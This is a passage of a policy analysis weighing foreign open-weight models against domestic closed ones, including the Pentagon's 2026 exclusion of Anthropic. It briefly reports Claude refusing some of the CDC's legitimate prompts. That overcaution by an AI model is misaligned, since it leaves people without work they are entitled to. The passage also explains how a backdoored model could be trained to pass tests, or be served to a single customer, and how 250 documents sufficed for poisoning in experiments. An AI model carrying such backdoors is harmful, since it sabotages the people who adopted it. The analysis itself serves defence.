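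| Funding for domestic open models | It needs no enforcement | Possibly very high | None | Removes the foreign developer, but not outsiders' poison |

#### Testing and standards

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that the government should publish tests of Chinese models, turn the results into standards, and then restrict models that fail. A ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to companies and allies, and it can't recall weights already downloaded. Its author, who once led AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release but the Commerce Department held the results for months.

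CAISI would need about $60 million a year for regular testing, according to Just Security. If 1,000 companies each paid for a $60,000 audit of the same popular model, they would spend as much in total to learn roughly the same thing. NIST can't make its standards binding, but customers can write them into contracts, as the Defense Department did with NIST's rules for protecting sensitive information.

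The claim that the presence of backdoors is "measurable", like a model's resistance to jailbreaks, is the weak point, because testers cannot count triggers that nobody has tried and a hostile developer could train its model to pass the published standard. Standards would help adopters avoid easily hijacked models like the original R1, but would do little to protect them from deliberate sabotage.

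#### Certification

Fedasiuk suggests a certificate for model weights, modeled on the Underwriters Laboratories mark, which shows that an electrical product has passed safety tests. The Commerce Department could also require sites that distribute models to document where each one came from and scan it for known signs of poisoning. These sites currently choose how much to check. In 2025 Pillar Security found a way to hide malicious instructions in a type of file used for 1.5 million models, but Hugging Face, a distribution site, declined to treat it as a security problem.

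A certificate would be useful if it named the exact file, the tests and how likely those tests were to detect sabotage. But most buyers would see only the certification mark, and some might drop the limits on access that protect them from whatever the tests missed. Fedasiuk concedes that a certificate can't rule out a backdoor, and also expects skilled attackers to move to sites beyond American control.

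#### Disclosure

The Trump administration has discussed making companies disclose that they use Chinese models. Under the plan, a company like Airbnb would have to post this on its website, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The aim is to discourage the use of Chinese AI without a ban that would anger industry or Beijing. It's uncertain whether the administration will go ahead with the plan.

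Others have proposed different labels. Fedasiuk wants AI services to disclose where they process and store users' data, which would help customers avoid servers in China. Gao and Huang (2026) report in *GT investigates* that Tal Feldman, who has built AI models for the US government, proposed a label such as "Made for China" for any product based on a Chinese model. According to Just Security, labels are meaningless unless customers can also see good public test results.

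The First Amendment limits what the government can make a company say. In 2014 a federal appeals court upheld mandatory labels showing which country meat came from, because they stated plain facts about the product. In 2015 the same court rejected a rule that made companies declare on their websites that their products hadn't been found "conflict free", a phrase about minerals from the war in Congo, but left their other reporting duties in place. "This assistant uses Qwen, a model from Alibaba" resembles the meat label, while "Made for China" is closer to the rejected phrase because it implies a purpose that nobody has proved.

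A confidential register would avoid most of this problem and be more useful against a backdoor. Companies could tell CISA which base models they run and what each one can access. If a researcher published a working trigger for a backdoor in one of those models, CISA could warn every affected company the same day. It could also see when too many companies depend on one model. Companies would have little reason to hide a model, since listing it wouldn't embarrass them, but some would still not know which models their vendors use.

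Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, proposed in a July post to discourage the use of Chinese open models by creating "large amounts of regulatory risk" around them instead of banning them. Gao and Huang, whose newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, quote the post. This approach might reduce the number of users with little effort, but it gives the remaining ones no reason to be careful, because a company that keeps Qwen offline faces the same risk as one that gives it administrator credentials.

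#### Minimum standards for cloud hosts

Fedasiuk proposes requiring any model served through an American cloud to pass tests such as CAISI's jailbreak benchmarks. Most users of large models rent computers instead of buying them, so a rule for cloud companies would reach many people through a few firms. The Commerce Department could impose the rule under the powers it used to restrict Chinese technology in connected cars.

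Cloud companies currently promise little about the models they host. Microsoft said in 2025 that it had tested R1 before hosting it. According to Just Security, Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves the safety assessment to the customer. At the least, hosts should have to disclose what they tested.

A jailbreak threshold would mainly stop criminals from renting a compliant model. It wouldn't make the weights any safer for an honest adopter, and it could make things worse if a company that can no longer rent Kimi from an American cloud sends its prompts to Moonshot's own API in China. The threshold would have to apply to that API too.

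Speech law matters more if the standard covers political content. Just Security includes "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary" among the things to measure. An agency can reject a model for its own use because the model repeats Beijing's positions, but using the same reason to bar private companies from offering it would penalize political content. When the Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok in January 2025, it relied on the danger of China collecting Americans' data. That reasoning wouldn't support a ban on private use of an offline model, which sends no data to anyone. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, but it is unsettled whether model weights would get the same protection.

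#### Domestic open models

The House chairmen and the bill reported by The Star would both promote American open models. Promotion would impose no requirements on anyone and would raise no free-speech problem. If an American model were as good and as cheap as Qwen, most American companies would have little reason to run Qwen. Fedasiuk argues that restrictions alone won't turn people in poorer countries away from Chinese models, which they choose because they cost less.

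This measure would help against a backdoor that tests can't find, because it would replace a developer that Beijing can compel. It would take years and a lot of money, and strangers could still poison the training data with documents they put on the web. An Indian ministry would also have to trust an American developer instead of a Chinese one, and might not consider that an improvement.

#### Exclusion by access

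The Commerce Department's 2024 ban on Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, offers a better basis for exclusion than the DeepSeek order does. According to Just Security, the department found that Russian law required the company to cooperate with the intelligence services, and that antivirus software has privileged access to its users' computers. The risk was therefore unacceptable however well the product performed. Because this reasoning doesn't depend on test results, it holds even if a backdoor is too well hidden for testing to find.

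Antivirus software comes with privileged access, but adopters decide how much access to give an AI model. A rule for agencies could therefore keep all models from developers under such laws, and all derivatives of their weights, away from administrator credentials, payment systems and other critical functions. The research office could still use DeepSeek or Qwen to summarize public documents on its offline server. Inspectors would have more work than with a list of banned names, because they would have to check what each model can access, but agencies already have to document that for every system they authorize.

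## Foreign open weights or closed domestic models: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Adopters that reject Chinese weights usually turn to a closed American model because they assume they can trust an American supplier. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided that it couldn't trust Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and excluded it, partly under the same 2018 law that DHS later used against DeepSeek. The public record of the case contains no evidence of a backdoor in Claude.

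### A quarrel over two contract terms

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute began. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

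In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous warfare and surveillance but dropped most of the others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

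On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation, which he made formal on March 3.

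### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713, part of the 2018 act, covers risks from "any person" and adds the broader verb "manipulate". Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review a designation under the second law, so Anthropic had to file two suits to challenge both designations.

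On August 27 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, set aside the first designation. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also ruled that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, and that openly insisting on contract terms isn't one.

Lin didn't believe that officials really feared sabotage. Their whole justification was a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract, wrote one business day after Hegseth's announcement. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

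The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the second designation and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts' disagreement about free speech came from their views of the Pentagon's motive, not from the wording of the two laws. The majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, while Lin thought it had done so for criticizing the government.

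Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears in a list with words like "sabotage", so it should mean deliberate, deceptive subversion. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes her as saying that the majority's reading makes any contractor that will enforce its own restrictions "not only a risk but a certainty". CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

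On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the full court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

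### Why the next version counts as a risk

The government first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation, but soon dropped this argument. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't change the model, shut it down or see the Pentagon's prompts after handing it over. Anthropic also can't enforce its two restrictions with software, so they are only contractual promises.

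The remaining concern was the next version of Claude, and on that the D.C. Circuit accepted the government's reasoning. Anthropic decides how to train each new version, and training determines what the model will do. The Pentagon has to keep upgrading, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. Each upgrade therefore gives Anthropic a chance to make Claude refuse something the Pentagon wants. The majority held that the 2018 law covers such a risk even if the company's intentions are noble.

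Apart from the legal step, all of this is true of every developer. A company that upgrades from one Qwen model to the next gives Alibaba the same opportunity. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so Anthropic differed only in that officials didn't trust it. In terms of the payment company's calculation, the Pentagon assigned a higher prior probability of sabotage to Anthropic than to its other suppliers, though nothing about the weights justified it.

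The argument also explains the risk of dependence better than the risk of sabotage. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before anyone uses it. If Anthropic trained the next version to refuse targeting requests, those tests would probably reveal it in a day, and the Pentagon could keep the old version while it looked for another supplier. A version with a secret trigger might well pass the tests. Lin faulted the Pentagon for never explaining why its tests weren't enough. The Pentagon could have cited the poor detection rates in published experiments, but the same argument would have applied to its other suppliers.

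The majority also allowed Hegseth to make a "clean break" instead of examining each use of Claude separately. That may be lawful, but it's a poor model for other adopters, because a supplier that might refuse to help with weapons is no threat to an office that uses its model to summarize regulations.

### Six differences

Claude's deployment on the Pentagon's systems is unusual, because most customers reach a closed model over the internet. The table compares both arrangements with a self-hosted foreign model.

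| Question | Foreign open weights, self-hosted | Closed domestic model over the internet | Claude on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect the weights? | The adopter and anyone else | The developer | Anthropic, while the Pentagon can test the model's behavior |
| Who can change the model after approval? | The adopter | The developer | The Pentagon, by installing a new version |
| Who sees the prompts? | The adopter | The developer or its cloud host | Not Anthropic |
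| Who can cut off service? | The adopter's own government | The developer, the host or the government | The Pentagon, though Anthropic can withhold new versions |
| What does the developer lose if it misbehaves? | Reputation and future sales | Current revenue, reputation and possibly its freedom from prosecution | The same, plus its clearance |
| What can the adopter do after harm? | Very little | Sue, within the contract's limits | Sue, or exclude the supplier |

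### Weights that anyone can inspect and nobody can read

Open-model advocates often argue that open weights are safer because anyone can inspect them. The weights do allow tests that an outside customer of a closed model can't run. The payment company can run Microsoft's trigger scanner on a Qwen model, compare the model's internal activity with that of a trusted one, or retrain it to see what changes. The company can also send ten million test prompts without revealing to the developer what it is looking for. A customer of a closed model can only send prompts and read the answers, and the developer may block the account if the prompts look like an attack.

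None of this makes the weights understandable. The extra tests can make up for the higher prior risk of a foreign developer's model only if they are good enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the company puts the chance of a backdoor at 5 percent for the Chinese model and 1 percent for the American one, and has no useful way to search the American one. If an audit with a detection power of 90 percent finds nothing, the Chinese model's risk falls to 0.5 percent, making it the safer of the two. At 60 percent, the risk falls only to 2.1 percent, and the American model is still safer. The break-even point is a detection power of about 81 percent. One scanner has exceeded that in experiments, though it might do far worse against a developer that had prepared for it.

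The developer of a closed model can inspect much more than any outsider can, because it also has the training data and records. But its customers have to take its word for what it found. An independent auditor with the same access could help them, but only if the developer agreed to the audit and to publishing the results.

### Changes, prompts and shutdowns

Open weights have a clearer advantage after approval. The payment company can check a downloaded model's hash to confirm that the weights haven't changed. When it uses a closed model over the internet, it requests a named version and trusts the provider to keep running the same weights. The provider could compress the model, add a filter or replace it.

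The provider also knows which account sent each request, so it could give a sabotaged model to one customer and a clean one to everyone else. The sabotage wouldn't need a trigger, and no other customer's audit would reveal it. A developer that publishes its weights has to give everyone the same file, which thousands of researchers can search for backdoors, even years later. There is no evidence that any American provider has targeted a customer this way, but a customer would have great difficulty detecting it.

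Ordinary safeguards can also disrupt an agency's work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. According to Judge Lin, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and nothing suggested malice. An agency with its own copy of a model could have made the fix itself if it had engineers who knew how.

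Self-hosting an open-weight model keeps a company's prompts on its own computers. The developer or cloud host of a closed model normally processes prompts on its own servers, where its employees or a hacker might read them, or a court might order it to disclose them. The Pentagon's arrangement shows that a closed developer can agree not to process prompts itself if the customer is large enough, but the payment company probably can't get the same terms.

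Trump's order showed how quickly civilian agencies could lose a domestic model. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that relied on it. Lin later ruled that eight civilian agencies had acted unlawfully, but until then an agency that had built its work around Claude had to stop or find a substitute.

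An adopter should therefore include the cost of a forced replacement for American models as well as Chinese ones. The payment company put this expected cost at $100,000 a year for its Chinese model. If the American model is a fifth as likely to need replacing, the figure for it is $20,000 a year, and only the $80,000 difference counts against the Chinese model.

### Is a domestic developer safer?

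A domestic developer has more to lose from sabotaging its models than a foreign one does. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. A proven backdoor would presumably cost it more. Its engineers could also go to prison for planting one, while a Chinese engineer who did so on orders from Beijing would have little to fear from an American court.

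Contracts provide less protection than they seem to. Software vendors commonly limit their liability, often to about what the customer paid over a year. If the payment company pays $1 million a year for the American model and loses $50 million to a backdoor, that limit would cap its recovery at 2 percent of the loss. It would also have to prove what happened inside a model it can't examine. But it would have a company to sue and a judge who could order that company to hand over its records. Nobody outside China can easily demand records from Alibaba or DeepSeek.

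Two dangers remain whatever the law does. Outsiders can poison an honest American developer's training data, and 250 documents were enough in experiments by Souly and colleagues. An employee could also change the training data or the weights without the company's knowledge, so trusting a company means trusting everyone it gives access. The Justice Department has charged an OpenAI engineer over a recording device allegedly hidden in an executive conference room, though the case is unproven and doesn't involve tampering with a model.

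Beijing can compel a developer to cooperate, as critics of Chinese models point out, and Hegseth threatened to do the same to Anthropic. But Anthropic could refuse in public, sue the government and win one of its two cases, while a Chinese company that received a secret order could probably do none of this. The D.C. Circuit's ruling narrows this difference somewhat by making refusal more expensive for American companies, but the difference is still large.

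Hegseth's demand is only weak evidence of a sabotage risk for American adopters. He wanted a model with fewer restrictions for the Pentagon's own use, and no one has claimed that he asked for a hidden flaw in anyone else's model. Foreign adopters have more reason to worry about what an American government might ask for next.

### Who argues for what

Advocates of open models, such as NVIDIA and Mozilla, emphasize that customers can control what they download. They are mostly right, but this argument is weaker when the concern is hidden behavior. NVIDIA also profits from self-hosting.

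Closed-model developers cite their safety measures. Anthropic's commercial Claude, for example, has training meant to align it with human values, monitoring that can intervene during harmful use, and a usage policy. These measures protect the public from users and from the model's own mistakes. They don't protect a customer who distrusts Anthropic, because Anthropic runs them. Anthropic also sells access to closed models, so it gains when buyers reject open ones. In court, however, it had an interest in stressing how little control it keeps after delivery, and the California record supports that claim.

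The security agencies have different views. CISA's main concern about open models is missing provenance, while Michael's memo warned of a "black box controlled by a hostile party". Michael is a military technology official, but he was also trying to win a negotiation, which is a good reason for someone else to write the risk assessment. The Pentagon's rules assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence.

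*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) lists 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the government. Those who filed in support of Anthropic included retired senior officers, former national security officials, trade groups whose members sell to the Pentagon, and employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google. The number of briefs shows that many people feared a precedent, but it isn't evidence of whether Claude is safe.

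### When every leading model is foreign

India has no leading domestic model for a ministry to choose. Most countries are choosing mainly between American and Chinese suppliers, though there are some smaller alternatives, such as the Swiss model Apertus.

For such an adopter, a closed American model is also foreign, and it has all the disadvantages of a closed model. The ministry's prompts go to an American company, and under the CLOUD Act of 2018 American authorities can demand data from that company, including data stored abroad. The American government could also restrict the service. Trump's order took effect within hours at some agencies of his own government. The ministry would probably have to bring any lawsuit under a contract the supplier wrote.

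Downloaded weights avoid most of these problems whether they come from China or the United States. Neither government can recall them or read the prompts. If the ministry fears a sudden loss of service more than sabotage, an open Chinese model may be a safer choice than a closed American one. An open American model may be better still if it's good enough for the work.

The risk of sabotage depends on who wants to harm the adopter. India has a border dispute with China, so its defense ministry should assign a high prior probability to a Chinese backdoor aimed at it. A fisheries department in a country that has no quarrel with China or the United States has less to fear from both, though it could still be harmed if it ran software sabotaged to harm someone else.

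A country outside the rivalry can use models from both sides to check each other, an option that American agencies increasingly lack. Suppose the Indian ministry thinks there's a 5 percent chance that a Chinese coding model has a backdoor and a 2 percent chance that an American one does. It could have the American model review all the code the Chinese model writes. The chance that both have a backdoor is only 0.1 percent if the two risks are independent. They may not be, because both models may have been trained on the same poisoned web pages, though Beijing and Washington are unlikely to have planned sabotage together. Even a reviewer without a backdoor can miss a well-hidden flaw, so the true risk is higher than 0.1 percent.

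Singapore has partly taken this approach by offering versions of its model built on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus. If one of those developers became unacceptable, users would already have a substitute in the region's languages. Small countries can share the cost of such work and of audits. Huawei paid for its own inspection in Britain, but no small country could easily get a developer to do the same.

### Matching the choice to the threat

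An adopter worried mainly about its data should host the model itself and block its outgoing connections. The developer's nationality matters much less for this threat than where the model runs. A downloaded copy from any country is also good protection against a supplier that might raise its prices, change its terms or retire a model, provided the adopter can accept an aging model for a while.

If the main threat is sabotage by a rival state, a domestic developer is the better choice for any job where a backdoor could do severe damage. Domestic open weights on the adopter's own servers are better than an equally capable closed domestic service, because the adopter can examine the weights and prevent changes to them. A closed model makes sense for an adopter without the engineers to keep its own servers secure, since a badly run server may be easier to attack than a well-run American cloud.

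A model's country of origin is a poor guide to its risk of hijacking or poisoned data. For hijacking, the adopter should compare test results for the exact versions it is considering and limit what the agent can do. For poisoned data, it needs checks that don't rely on the model.

The payment company could use different suppliers for different tasks. It could run Qwen on the offline summarizer, where a backdoor could do little harm, and put a closed American model behind the refund agent, with the same caps on refunds. The coding assistant is the hardest choice. A Chinese model would let the company keep its source code in-house but might plant a flaw in it. The closed American model is less likely to plant a flaw, but using it means sending the code to an outside supplier. If the company already stores its code with an American cloud provider, sending it to another American supplier adds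 less risk than a flaw in its payment software would, so it should probably use the American model for coding too.
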